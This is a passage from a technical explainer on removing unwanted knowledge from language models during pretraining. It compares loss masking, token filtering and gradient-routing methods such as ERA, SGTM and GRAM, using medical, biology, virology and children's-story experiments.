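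The filtered models scored around chance on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and on MedQA-USMLE, which is modelled on the US licensing exam. Multiple-choice exams like these are close to an ideal test for knowledge that a model can use but not express, because the model reads the medical terms in the question and options and only has to produce the letter A, B, C or D. If masked text had taught the models to understand medicine without being able to write about it, they should have scored above chance. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no effect on other subjects.

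This evidence is limited because the exams were too hard for models of this size to show much. Rathi and Radford also tested smaller models, and even the unfiltered ones did too badly to be informative. Document filtering also brought scores close to chance, although its slowdown was only about 30×. A model with no medical knowledge would probably score about the same as one with the knowledge of a weak student. Masking therefore can't have left most of the baseline's medical ability in place, but a modest amount could have survived undetected.

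Glarou and Jaggi avoid this problem by measuring the loss on the text of the correct answer, which can show small differences even when a model's choices are no better than guesses. They repeated the medical experiment on FineWeb-Edu with their own classifiers. When each method filtered about 20% of the tokens, token removal raised the loss on correct medical answers by 3.04 in their models of about a billion parameters, more than twice as much as document filtering. This supports the claim that token filtering removes more medical knowledge than document filtering. With 15% of tokens filtered, the increase in loss from token filtering also grew with model size, from 2.39 at 113 million parameters to 2.61 at 521 million.

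Glarou and Jaggi's results are less favourable to the claim that token filtering is more precise. Token filtering raised the loss on biology answers by 1.01. As with medicine, this was more than twice the increase from document filtering, so both methods raised the loss on medicine about three times as much as on biology. Rathi and Radford compared the methods at equal medical loss and measured biology on research papers, so these results don't refute theirs, but they do suggest that the advantage of token filtering depends on the classifier and the test. Glarou and Jaggi used only token removal, which leaves Rathi and Radford's results for loss masking without an independent check.

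Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to chat and asked them common health questions from a dataset called HealthSearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply was coherent, relevant and correct. According to the paper's main text, token filtering made replies 4 times less coherent and relevant and 10 times less correct, but according to the graph's caption, correctness fell by a factor of up to 20, and relevance and coherence by a factor of 3. The "up to" may mean that the caption describes the worse of the two token-filtered models. By either account, the filtered models were clearly bad at answering medical questions, while their replies to ordinary requests were only slightly worse than the baseline's.

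The paper prints replies to five randomly chosen questions, and these give a better feel for what the masked model does and doesn't know:

| Question | Loss masking | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| How do adults get botulism? | From bullying, peer pressure and social media | It is the formation of a new cell |
| Can lung cancer be cured? | No clear answer, but names smoking as a cause | Yes, with regular lung cleaning and no sunlight |
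| How does a cold differ from Covid? | Covid is a virus; both involve freezing temperatures | Both are a lack of heat |
| Can diabetic retinopathy be corrected? | Gives sensible diet and exercise advice for diabetes | Discusses therapy in the psychological sense |
| How do doctors treat an arterial thrombus? | It is an infection, treated with medications | It is a heart disease, treated by monitoring blood pressure |

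The unfiltered model correctly answered that people get botulism from contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong microbes as the cause. The masked model described botulism as something that happens to teenagers, and seems not to have learned what botulism is.

The masked model did know something about the next three subjects. It connected lung cancer with smoking, Covid with a virus and diabetic retinopathy with diabetes, while the model trained with token removal made none of these connections. One would expect this if masking let the model learn what tends to follow a medical term. Pages about lung cancer often mention smoking, and the classifier may well have left the word "smoking" unflagged. Some of this knowledge may also have come from text that Rathi and Radford meant to keep, since they count wellness and public health as non-medical. Five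 replies per model are far too few to confirm either explanation. The masked model's knowledge was also very shallow, since its advice for diabetic retinopathy was to eat more vegetables, which does not treat a damaged retina.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The studies differ mainly in what they count as knowledge. Wang and colleagues tested whether hidden states separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Rathi and Radford similarly tested whether probes could tell medical tokens from non-medical ones. Their filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered model, although small filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. So a model can recognise a subject without knowing much about it. For toxicity, Wang and colleagues tested only recognition. The equivalent of a medical exam would include questions about which group a slur targets or what a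 coded insult means, and a masked model might well fail it.

Toxicity is also easier than medicine to learn from surrounding text. Most of the words in an insult are common in harmless text, so a model learns them anyway and only has to learn how people combine them. Rathi and Radford make this point to explain why research on toxicity and on medicine can reach different conclusions. The next commenter's reaction, such as "that was uncalled for", is often enough to show that a remark was hostile. Medicine consists of thousands of separate facts, and a model can learn each one from unflagged text only if that text hints at it. A sentence saying that the patient felt better by Sunday reveals very little about the drug.

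Wang and colleagues masked 54% of their Reddit text, and about 50% of the tokens were medical in the documents that Rathi and Radford's document classifier called medical. These proportions are too similar to explain the difference, but the content of the remaining text differs. Rathi and Radford's labelling method deliberately extends from a medical term to its neighbours, so that it covers a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". This removes the words that depend most closely on the medical ones from the unmasked text. In the TOFU experiment, the mask covered only the names and left every fact about them in place.

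About 77% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu contained at least one medical token, so the masked medical model had many chances to learn from flagged tokens that it could use to predict unflagged ones. Its poor performance is therefore more impressive than it would be if the medical text had been confined to a few specialist pages. It suggests that most unflagged text doesn't depend much on medical knowledge.

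Still, the method doesn't guarantee this outcome. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining (2026)* describes an experiment in which some training tokens were predictably wrong. These tokens did more damage as context than as targets. Masking the loss on exactly those tokens undid none of the damage, whereas keeping the loss and visibly marking them undid about 40%. The experiment tested wrong tokens rather than dangerous knowledge, but it shows that a token can strongly influence a model that never trains to predict it. If ordinary text does depend on a masked subject, more of the model's knowledge of it will probably survive than Rathi and Radford found with medicine.

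The timing of the masking also matters, because masking stops a model from learning to predict flagged text from then on but does not undo what it learned before. OLMo 1B had nearly finished training when Wang and colleagues introduced the Reddit text. It already understood ordinary English and, despite the filtering, had probably seen many of the same insults. Training on the masked text could build on that knowledge. Rathi and Radford masked medicine from the first step, so their model had no medical knowledge to build on. In models of up to 521 million parameters, masking was about ten times less effective when they delayed it until 40% of the way through training.

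A developer who wants an ignorant model therefore needs to mask from the beginning. The effect of early masking is less clear for a developer who wants a model that understands toxicity. The model would be less likely to write insults, since it would never have trained on the flagged ones, but it might also be worse at recognising them. Wang and colleagues leave pretraining from scratch to future work, mainly because of its cost.

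## How does gradient routing confine knowledge to removable parameters?

Gradient routing confines what a model learns from flagged text to a reserved set of parameters, whereas loss masking only controls which tokens the model learns to predict. When the developer deletes the reserved parameters, whatever the model learned about digitalis from the country doctor's profile should disappear.

### A weight on every edge

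*Gradient Routing* defines the method on the network's computation graph. The nodes of this graph are the parameters, the intermediate values and, at the end, the loss. An edge runs from each node to every node that uses its value directly.

The backward pass travels along these edges in reverse. Write *D*(*v*) for the gradient at node *v*, which measures how much the loss would change if *v* changed slightly. *D* is 1 at the loss itself, and the backward pass calculates every other value like this:

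*D*(*v*) = Σᵤ *D*(*u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*

The sum runs over the nodes *u* that *v* feeds into. For each of them, the formula multiplies the effect of *v* on *u* by the effect of *u* on the loss, and then it adds up the products. This is the chain rule of calculus, and ordinary training uses it as it stands. Gradient routing adds one factor:

*D*(*v*) = Σᵤ α(*v*, *u*) · *D*(*u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*

The developer chooses the weight α for each edge and can vary it between training examples. A weight of 1 lets the gradient through unchanged, a weight of 0 blocks it, and a negative weight reverses it. If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary training. The forward pass doesn't use these weights, so they don't change the model's predictions for a given set of parameters.

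The experiments use one set of edge weights for forget data and another for retain data, and they change the weights on only a few kinds of edge. A large model has billions of edges, which is too many to set a separate weight for each one on every example.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two parameters, w_r and w_f, and predicts their sum. The developer will keep w_r and has reserved w_f for forget data. Both start at 0.5, so the model predicts 1, but a forget example has a target of 2.

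The loss is half the squared error, ½(prediction − target)². Its gradient with respect to the prediction is the prediction minus the target, which is −1. Raising either weight by some amount raises the prediction by the same amount, so the gradient on each weight is also −1. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary training adds 0.5 to both weights. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient passing from the prediction back to w_r by 0, so only w_f changes.

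| | w_r | w_f | Prediction | Prediction after deleting w_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| One ordinary step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| One routed step | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Many routed steps | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training reaches the target in one step, but it stores half of what the model learns in w_r, so deleting w_f doesn't remove that half. Routing takes more steps because it updates only w_f. It eventually reaches the same prediction, and everything the model learned is stored in w_f, so deleting w_f returns the prediction to 0.5.

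In a real network, routing takes very little code. *Gradient Routing* gives this line for the output of a layer, `act`:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

The function `detach()` returns the same numbers, but they count as constants in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask is. In the backward pass, only the first term carries a gradient, so the mask multiplies the gradient as α does in the formula. A negative mask also works. With a mask of −0.75, the forward value is still (−0.75 + 1.75) × `act` = `act`, but the gradient changes sign and shrinks by a quarter.

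The mask can restrict the gradient to a single entry of the hidden state. *Gradient Routing* describes an experiment with a 303-million-parameter model trained on educational web pages. At every position where the next token was "California", the mask blocked the gradient to all but one entry of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18. After training, the researchers shifted that entry by a fixed amount while the model was writing, and it wrote about California almost regardless of the topic. This shows that the model learned to represent the concept in the chosen entry, but not that the concept was absent from the rest of the network, as a developer who wanted to remove it would need.

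### ERA: add neurons, then cut them off

To use routing for removal, the developer must choose which parameters to reserve. Each transformer layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention uses several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The MLP processes each position separately. It turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, the activations of its neurons, and then uses them to update the hidden state.

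*Gradient Routing* reserves neurons in the MLPs. Earlier research had suggested that models store much of their factual knowledge there, and when the researchers tried attention heads instead, deleting them damaged the model's other abilities too much. The procedure is called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA):

1. Expand: add new neurons with random starting weights to the MLPs in some of the layers.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch. On selected tokens in forget documents, reduce or reverse the gradient to the original neurons in those layers, and leave the gradient to the new neurons unchanged.
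3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train the model very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

The main test used a 28-million-parameter model and simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total. The model had eight layers, and the researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five.

Most words in a story about a tree have nothing to do with trees, so routing did not apply to every token in a forget story. Its strength depended on how much more common a token was in forget stories than in the others. "Tree" occurred only in forget stories and got full routing. "Bird" was about four times as common in forget stories and got a weight partway between full routing and ordinary training. "Water" got almost ordinary training.

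Full routing in this experiment meant a weight of −0.75 on the original neurons, so whenever "tree" was the next word, the new neurons learned to predict it and the original ones learned not to. *Gradient Routing* calls this an "internal tug of war", and it makes the results harder to interpret. After ablation, the model may do badly on forest stories because the original neurons have learned to avoid the word "tree", even if the model still knows a lot about forests.

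To check whether ablation mainly suppressed particular words, the researchers compared ablated models with a model trained without the forget stories. The ablated models were worse at predicting the unrouted tokens in those stories but better at predicting the routed ones. Word suppression would have produced the opposite pattern, so it probably isn't the main explanation. The researchers call these measurements preliminary. In a larger experiment on virology, with a 700-million-parameter model, they used a weight so close to zero that it blocked the gradient.

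The repair step is necessary because ERA trains on retain data in the ordinary way, with the new neurons taking part in every prediction. The rest of the network therefore comes to depend on them for ordinary text too. In the virology experiment, deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss on educational web pages by 1.94. After 32 steps of further training on such pages, about 4 million tokens, the increase had fallen to 0.03. The smaller model usually needed no more than two steps on 64 stories.

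### SGTM: train the model to work without the reserved part

Shilov and colleagues designed Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM) to avoid this dependence. It reserves some of the attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. In their Wikipedia experiment, where biology was the forget set, they reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each of 16 layers, or about 4 million parameters in total, less than 2% of the model.

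SGTM treats the training data in three ways:

- On text labelled as forget data, the whole network makes the prediction, and the backward pass calculates the gradient for every parameter. The developer then sets the gradient to zero for all the retained parameters, so that the optimizer changes only the reserved ones.
- On text labelled as retain data, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero during the forward pass. The rest of the network has to make the prediction alone, and only the rest of the network learns from it.
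- On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual and updates everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

The two-weight model shows why it helps to switch off the reserved part on retain data. Both weights again start at 0.5, and a retain example has a target of 1. If both weights are active, the prediction is already correct, so training changes neither. Deleting w_f then cuts the prediction to 0.5, which is wrong for the retain example. If w_f is off during training on that example, the model predicts 0.5 and training moves w_r towards 1. Forget examples with a target of 2 can then move w_f to 1 as well. Deleting w_f now leaves a prediction of 1, which is correct for retain data.

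The model needs only some of this practice. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues labelled a random 10% of the non-biology text as retain data and left the other 90% unlabelled. Most ordinary text therefore still trained the reserved parameters along with the others, but the model regularly had to work without them.

### Why it matters which gradient the mask blocks

ERA and SGTM both stop forget data from updating the retained parameters. ERA masks the gradient on activations, the values that the neurons calculate, while SGTM masks the gradient on the parameters. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking activations lets more information from the forget data into the retained part of the network.

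One retained neuron in an MLP can serve as an example. The network multiplies the neuron's input by a weight *a* to get its activation, then multiplies the activation by a weight *b* to get its contribution to the output. (Real neurons also apply a nonlinear function in between, but this doesn't change the argument.) If the input is 1, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, then the activation and the contribution are both 0.5. Suppose a forget example puts a gradient of −1 on the output.

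| | How the backward pass gets the gradient | Ordinary training | Mask on the activation | Mask on the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*, the outgoing weight | output gradient × activation | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| The activation | output gradient × *b* | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| *a*, the incoming weight | activation gradient × input | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient reaches *a* through the activation, so a mask on the activation protects *a*. But the gradient for *b* comes from the output before the backward pass reaches the activation, so the mask doesn't protect *b*. The forget example therefore changes *b*, and the change remains after ablation because *b* belongs to a retained neuron. The same thing happens in attention to the matrix that combines the outputs of the heads.

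ERA also leaves some layers unmasked. In the children's-story experiment, it masked only five of the eight layers, so forget data fully updated the attention and MLPs of the other three. SGTM masks every layer. By default, it also prevents forget data from changing the embeddings, although Shilov and colleagues allowed this when the forget set was Spanish, because many Spanish tokens never occur in English text.

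A mask on the activation also distorts the gradient for reserved neurons in early layers, as the middle row of the table shows. These neurons affect the prediction partly through retained neurons in later layers. When the mask sets the gradient on those later activations to zero, the early neurons' gradient leaves out that part of their effect. SGTM calculates the full gradient and then discards the part that belongs to retained parameters, so the reserved neurons learn exactly as they would in ordinary training. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the activation mask used training compute much less efficiently.

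SGTM still fits the general definition of gradient routing, which lets the developer put the weight α on an edge leading out of a parameter instead of an activation. *Gradient Routing* notes that this amounts to choosing a separate learning rate for each parameter and each example.

### GRAM: one module for each domain

ERA and SGTM divide a network into a part to keep and a part to delete. A developer may want finer control, for example to give a vaccine laboratory a model that knows virology but not how to break into computers. Roland and colleagues designed Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) for this purpose. Next to the ordinary MLP in each layer, which they call the core, they add one small MLP for each restricted domain. In their 800-million-parameter model there were four of these, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each was a tenth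 as wide as the core. The output of the layer is:

output = core(*h*) + Σᵢ *m*ᵢ · moduleᵢ(*h*)

Here *h* is the hidden state that enters the layer, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. The developer sets each *m*ᵢ, unlike in a mixture-of-experts model, where the network learns which modules to use for each token.

On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the module always learns from the batch. The shared parameters, which include the core, attention and the embeddings, learn from it with a probability that Roland and colleagues set to 0.5 in this experiment and 0.3 in a smaller one with children's stories. On a batch of general text, the shared parameters always learn. Occasionally a randomly chosen module is also switched on and learns from the general text. This trains the core to work both with and without the modules,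 since customers will use the model in both states.

Virology text sometimes updates the shared parameters too, so that the small module doesn't have to handle virology alone. Raising the probability of these updates makes the full model better at virology but leaves more of what it learned outside the module.

The two-weight model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose w_f learns from every forget example and w_r from a fraction *p* of them. If the steps are small, w_r moves *p* times as far as w_f, so *p*/(1 + *p*) of the total learning is in w_r and remains after w_f is deleted.

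| Probability that the shared weight learns | Share of the learning that deletion can't remove |
|---|---|
| 0 (full routing) | 0% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 (ordinary training) | 50% |

These percentages are probably too pessimistic for a real network. The 800-million-parameter experiment used 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each restricted domain. The shared parameters therefore learn mostly from general text, and those updates may well overwrite some of what they learned from virology text. Roland and colleagues found that after its modules were deleted, the model performed about as well on the restricted domains as a model trained on filtered data. But virology text still directly trains the parameters that every user has access to, so the case for GRAM depends more on such measurements than the case for SGTM does.

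Roland and colleagues also give each module its own optimizer, as Shilov and colleagues did for the reserved and retained parameters. This is probably because common optimizers update a parameter using a running average of its past gradients. If one optimizer handled the whole network, a parameter with a gradient of zero would keep moving in the direction of its earlier updates.

| | ERA | SGTM | GRAM |
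|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved parameters | Neurons in some layers | Neurons and attention heads in every layer | A small MLP per domain in every layer |
| What forget data updates | Reserved neurons, unmasked layers and some outgoing weights | Reserved parameters only | The domain's module always, shared parameters sometimes |
| Reserved part on retain data | On | Off | Usually off, sometimes one module on |
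| After training | Delete, then repair briefly | Delete | Switch each module on or off |

### Related designs

Many earlier methods also give different data to different parts of a network. The methods differ mainly in how much the parts share, which determines how much each part must learn separately.

SISA (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) divides the training data into several portions, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs. To remove some data, the developer drops the model that trained on it. This removes all of the data's influence, but no model benefits from the data used to train the others.

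DEMix layers (Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) give each domain its own MLP, or expert, while all domains share the attention layers. Only the expert for the current domain runs. Roland and colleagues found that this worked badly when the domains differed greatly in size. An expert for a rare topic has to learn basic language from the little text it gets, because it can't use what the other experts have learned. GRAM's core always runs, so its virology module can specialize in virology.

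According to *Gradient Routing*, DEMix separates both the learning and the computation, whereas gradient routing separates only the learning. When the model processes text about digitalis, the reserved neurons can use what the retained neurons have learned about grammar, plants and people, so they only need to store what is missing. Because the computation is shared, the reserved neurons can also contribute when the model processes unlabelled forget text, which DEMix doesn't allow.

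Adapters such as LoRA (Hu and colleagues, 2022) come closest to SGTM in how they treat forget data. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer adds to a finished model. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the adapter might consist of two thin matrices with 8,000 weights each, whose product is added to the original. During fine-tuning, the whole model makes the prediction but only the adapter's weights change. Shilov and colleagues point out this similarity to SGTM. The methods differ in the order of training. With LoRA, the developer first trains the base model on filtered text and then freezes it, so labelled forget text never changes it, whereas gradient routing trains the reserved and retained parameters together from the start.

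Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan's memorization sinks (2025) apply similar ideas to much smaller pieces of knowledge, confining what a model memorises from particular examples to designated MLP neurons. According to Shilov and colleagues, this is close to a version of SGTM that masks only the MLP's incoming weights and lets forget data update the attention heads and the MLP's outgoing weights. That version left more biology knowledge in their Wikipedia model at any given level of general ability.

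*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), by the same researchers, goes further with a method called NULLs. Each MLP in the model has 500 general neurons that all text shares, plus other neurons that the developer can switch off for a particular source. One experiment treated each of six million Wikipedia articles as a separate source, and another targeted a larger body of connected text about Harry Potter.

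Removing a single article requires deciding which facts should go, a question that hardly comes up when removing a whole field like virology. Many facts in an article also appear elsewhere, and the model should keep those. Even a fact that appears only in that article may be easy to guess from other articles. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* therefore compares the model after removal with one retrained without the article, and counts a fact as unique to the article only if the retrained model prefers wrong answers to the right one. Roland and colleagues note that, unlike GRAM, NULLs doesn't limit how much forget data updates the shared parameters.

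Golechha and colleagues (2025) tried to get separate modules without labels by training networks with a penalty that encouraged neurons to form clusters that interact little with each other. Roland and colleagues report that the networks used smaller groups of neurons for each task, but the clusters didn't specialise any more than before. A developer who wants virology knowledge in a particular part of the network apparently has to label the virology text.

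### Choosing the place before training

An alternative is to train a model normally, then find and delete the parameters that hold the unwanted knowledge. This has had limited success, although it can be applied to existing models and doesn't require the developer to decide in advance what to remove. *Gradient Routing* cites Lo and colleagues (2024), who pruned neurons to remove a concept and found that the models relearned it very quickly. The paper suggests that the pruning may have missed part of the relevant network, because researchers are still not good at working out which parts of a model carry out a given task.

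In the two-weight model, both weights are 1.0 after ordinary training, and each holds half of what the model learned from the forget example. Even someone who understood the model perfectly could not remove only that learning by deleting weights, because deleting w_f leaves half of it behind and deleting both also destroys whatever w_r was doing before. Similarly, nothing in ordinary training keeps virology apart from the rest of biology, so a removable set of "virology parameters" may not exist. Gradient routing changes training to create such a set.

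It is also hard to check whether a search has found the right parameters, since nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by using a form of gradient routing to build test models. It continues the pretraining of a language model on personal details about six groups of people. Each group's details can update only its own set of parameters, and the sets don't overlap. Three groups form the forget set and three form the retain set. When an unlearning method tries to remove the forget groups, researchers can see whether it changed the parameters that hold those groups' details or other parameters.

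Redirection for Erasing Memory (Schoepf and colleagues, 2025) starts with a trained model, adds new neurons and moves the unwanted knowledge into them step by step, so that the developer can delete those neurons. The developer still chooses where the knowledge goes, but can do so after discovering the problem. This would be a great advantage over ERA, SGTM and GRAM, which can't remove a capability that nobody labeled before training.

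Choosing in advance where to put the knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will stay there. The reserved part of the network has to be big enough for what the developer routes to it, and *Gradient Routing* recommends small trial runs to find a suitable size. The rest of the network may also acquire the capability from data the developer meant to keep.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, researchers used an autoencoder, a network that compressed each image into a list of 32 numbers and then reconstructed the image from the list. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the list and 5–9 to the other. To find out what the second half contained, they trained a separate network to reconstruct all ten digits from that half alone. It reproduced 5–9 well, with an average error of 0.08 per pixel, but failed on 0–4, with an error of 0.32. The routing seemed to have worked as intended.

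But the setup also included a penalty that pushed the network to store as little as possible in the list, and this penalty was essential. When the researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder only on the digits 5–9, without the penalty, its list worked equally well for reconstructing 0–4, with an error of 0.08 for both groups. The network had never seen a 3, but it had learned about curves and strokes from 5, 6, 8 and 9, which is almost enough to reconstruct one. With a penalty, the error on 0–4 rose to 0.27, even without routing.

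Routing can keep the retained part of a network from learning anything from images of 3s, but that part will still learn from images of 8s most of what it needs to handle 3s. Similarly, if a developer routes virology elsewhere but keeps general biology, the retained part will gain some ability in virology from the biology, just as a model trained on perfectly filtered data would. The developer could try to reduce that ability further with a penalty like the one in the digit experiment, but this would probably make the model worse at biology too.

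## How close do ablated models come to models that never saw the text?

If gradient routing works, an ablated model should be as bad on the forget set as a filtered model and as good on everything else. The first experiments fell short, even with a label on every forget document. Later ones came close, and in the largest models so far, ablated and filtered models have almost identical losses on the forget set. Alex Cloud co-wrote the ERA, SGTM and GRAM papers, so these results don't come from independent teams.

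### Forest stories and virology

*Gradient Routing* compared ERA with data filtering and RMU on children's stories. When every forest story was labeled, RMU raised the loss on forest stories the most, but filtering was the most robust to further training on 64 of those stories. ERA also raised the loss on stories without trees, and this damage grew with the amount of text it routed. When the paper corrected for this damage, ERA was about as robust to the further training as RMU.

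Routing did at least put forest knowledge into the new neurons. As a control, the researchers added neurons to another model, trained it without routing, then deleted the neurons and repaired the model the same way. The deletion had a negligible effect.

Sample stories show more clearly than the losses how the ablated ERA model differed from the filtered model, which never saw a forest story. The researchers had each model continue an opening about a big oak tree. The filtered model wrote fairly fluently, but its stories showed no knowledge of what an oak is. In one, the oak is named Bob and goes to the store for some thread. The ERA model mentioned birds, squirrels and a branch, but its sentences were incoherent ("So one day it got a yummy"). When the opening was about a kind girl named Lily, the ERA model wrote mostly normal stories, though in one the characters found a toy "under a big,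 and the boy was very happy", presumably with the word "tree" missing.

In these samples, the ERA model seems to retain some information about trees but have trouble writing about them, and its stories are clearly different from the filtered model's. The samples are inconclusive, because there are only two per opening and the token measurements described earlier supported the opposite conclusion.

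In the 700-million-parameter virology experiment, the researchers picked 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "vaccine" and "cell", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted these neurons and repaired the model by training it on educational web pages. They then trained it for up to 20 steps on two documents about hazardous biology from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

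| Test text | Loss before deletion | Change just after deletion | Change after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.60 | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Hazardous biology, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | 2.57 | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| Educational web pages | 2.93 | +1.94 | +0.03 |

The deletion hurt the model's performance on ordinary web text even more than on biology. The selective effect appeared only after the repair, which restored performance on web text almost completely but left it somewhat worse on biology. The second row is encouraging because routing 20 words also affected the model's predictions of other words in the same subject.

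A rise of 0.18 is modest, meaning the model typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than before. The table also compares the model only with its own earlier state. The experiment shows that some virology knowledge ended up in the deleted neurons, but without a filtered model of the same size for comparison, it doesn't show how much remained in the rest of the model.

### Biology on Wikipedia

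Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM against filtering on real text with ordinary, imperfect labels. They trained models of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of which were biology, the forget set. They labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic among the 64 that Wikipedia's own classifier scores.

Labeling each article with a single topic is crude. An article on malaria would probably be labeled medicine, although much of it might describe how the parasite reproduces inside red blood cells. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the other topics most likely to contain biology. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more of their training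 on the remaining topics.

They then measured each model's loss on new articles about biology, the three related topics, and general subjects such as history and geography.

| Test articles | Order of final losses, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Biology | No filter, weak filter, strict filter, SGTM |
| Related topics | No filter, weak filter, SGTM, strict filter |
| General subjects | The two filters, no filter, SGTM |

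The SGTM model was worse at biology than the model trained on strictly filtered data, even though SGTM trained on all the biology articles and the strict filter removed them along with three neighbouring topics. The SGTM model was also better at those neighbouring topics. We can explain both results by following the malaria article through each kind of training.

- The strict filter deletes the article. The model learns nothing from it about the parasite, but also nothing about mosquito nets or the history of quinine.
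- The weak filter keeps the article, and all of it updates the whole network. The model learns about nets and quinine, and about the parasite too.
- SGTM most likely leaves the article unlabelled, so all of it updates the whole network, including the reserved parameters. Those parameters already specialise in biology because of the labelled articles, so they tend to pick up the part about the parasite. Ablation then removes much of that part and leaves more of the rest.

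This tendency, called absorption, also explains how SGTM can forget more than the strict filter. Biology appears in articles that neither filter removes, such as a biography of Charles Darwin or a page about a national park. A filtered model learns that biology throughout its network, while an SGTM model can store some of it in the reserved parameters.

General damage could produce a similar result, because a model that is worse at everything is also worse at biology. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues plotted the losses throughout training and compared SGTM and filtered models at points where both had the same loss on general subjects. SGTM still had the higher biology loss, and the same was true when they matched the models on related topics instead.

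It is less clear that a higher biology loss brings the model closer to one that never saw any biology. Such a model would do worse on biology than either filtered model, since both were trained on text about Darwin, but nobody knows how much worse. SGTM could in principle overshoot by removing knowledge that biology shares with other subjects. The results on English and Spanish stories, where perfect filtering is possible, are somewhat reassuring. SGTM's final loss on Spanish was almost the same as the perfectly filtered model's, even with 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled.

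A high average loss can also be misleading if it comes from a small set of words. Suppose ablation made "mitochondria" and a few hundred other terms almost impossible for the model to produce, but left everything else it knew about cells intact. The average loss on biology articles would rise a lot, because a token's loss grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Shilov and colleagues guarded against this in two ways.

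First, they calibrated every model after training and before measuring its loss, by fitting a constant for each token in the vocabulary and adding it to that token's score. This lets a word that ablation has made less likely everywhere return to a reasonable overall frequency, but it can't help the model predict where the word belongs. Second, they plotted the losses of individual tokens in the biology articles. SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered models did, and no large group with extreme losses. The model had become worse at biology text in general, as we would expect if it had lost knowledge of the subject.

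### How to read a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results for GRAM as compute ratios. Like the compute slowdown, a compute ratio turns a loss into an amount of training, but the reference is an unfiltered model of the same size partway through its training, not a smaller one that has finished. Roland and colleagues calculate it separately for each subject:

1. Train a baseline on all the data and measure its loss on the subject about 100 times along the way.
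2. Fit a curve to these measurements, with *s* as the number of training steps: loss = *A* · (*s* + *s*₀)^(−α).
3. Take the final loss of the model under test and use the curve to find the step at which the baseline had the same loss.
4. Divide that step by the step that the curve gives for the baseline's own final loss.

For example, suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology papers after *s* steps is 6 · *s*^(−0.1). These numbers are invented to illustrate the scale.

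| Final loss of the model under test | Step at which the baseline matches it | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 14,600, by extending the curve | 1.46 |
| 2.39 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 2.56 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 3.01 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

A model with a ratio of 0.50 predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did halfway through training. In this example, its loss is only 7% higher than the baseline's final loss, because most of the improvement comes early in training. Likewise, a model with a ratio well above 1 can have a loss only slightly lower than the baseline's, 4% lower in this example. The ratio for a forgotten subject should be low, but it may be well above zero even for a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

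### Story topics

The first GRAM experiment used two million artificial children's stories, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues restricted the first four topics in alphabetical order and gave each its own module in a model of 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained filtered models from scratch, one on the other 44 topics and four on those 44 plus one restricted topic each. Each figure below is an average over three training runs, which Roland and colleagues list for the models with no restricted topic and for GRAM with one module switched on.

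| Topic | Filtered model without the topic | GRAM with all modules off | GRAM with the topic's module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

With its modules off, GRAM is within 0.03 of the filtered model on every topic. On the 44 general topics, GRAM scores 0.94 and the filtered model scores 0.95. The match means most for deadlines and aliens, where the module makes a big difference. It means very little for bygone eras, because the other stories teach the model almost everything it needs to predict a story set long ago.

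The ablated GRAM model also writes like a filtered model, whereas the ERA model writes broken sentences. In one example, a boy named Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. He meets a small glowing alien when the module for aliens is on, and sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off. The filtered model's story also has a robot, which jumps out of a dancing broomstick.

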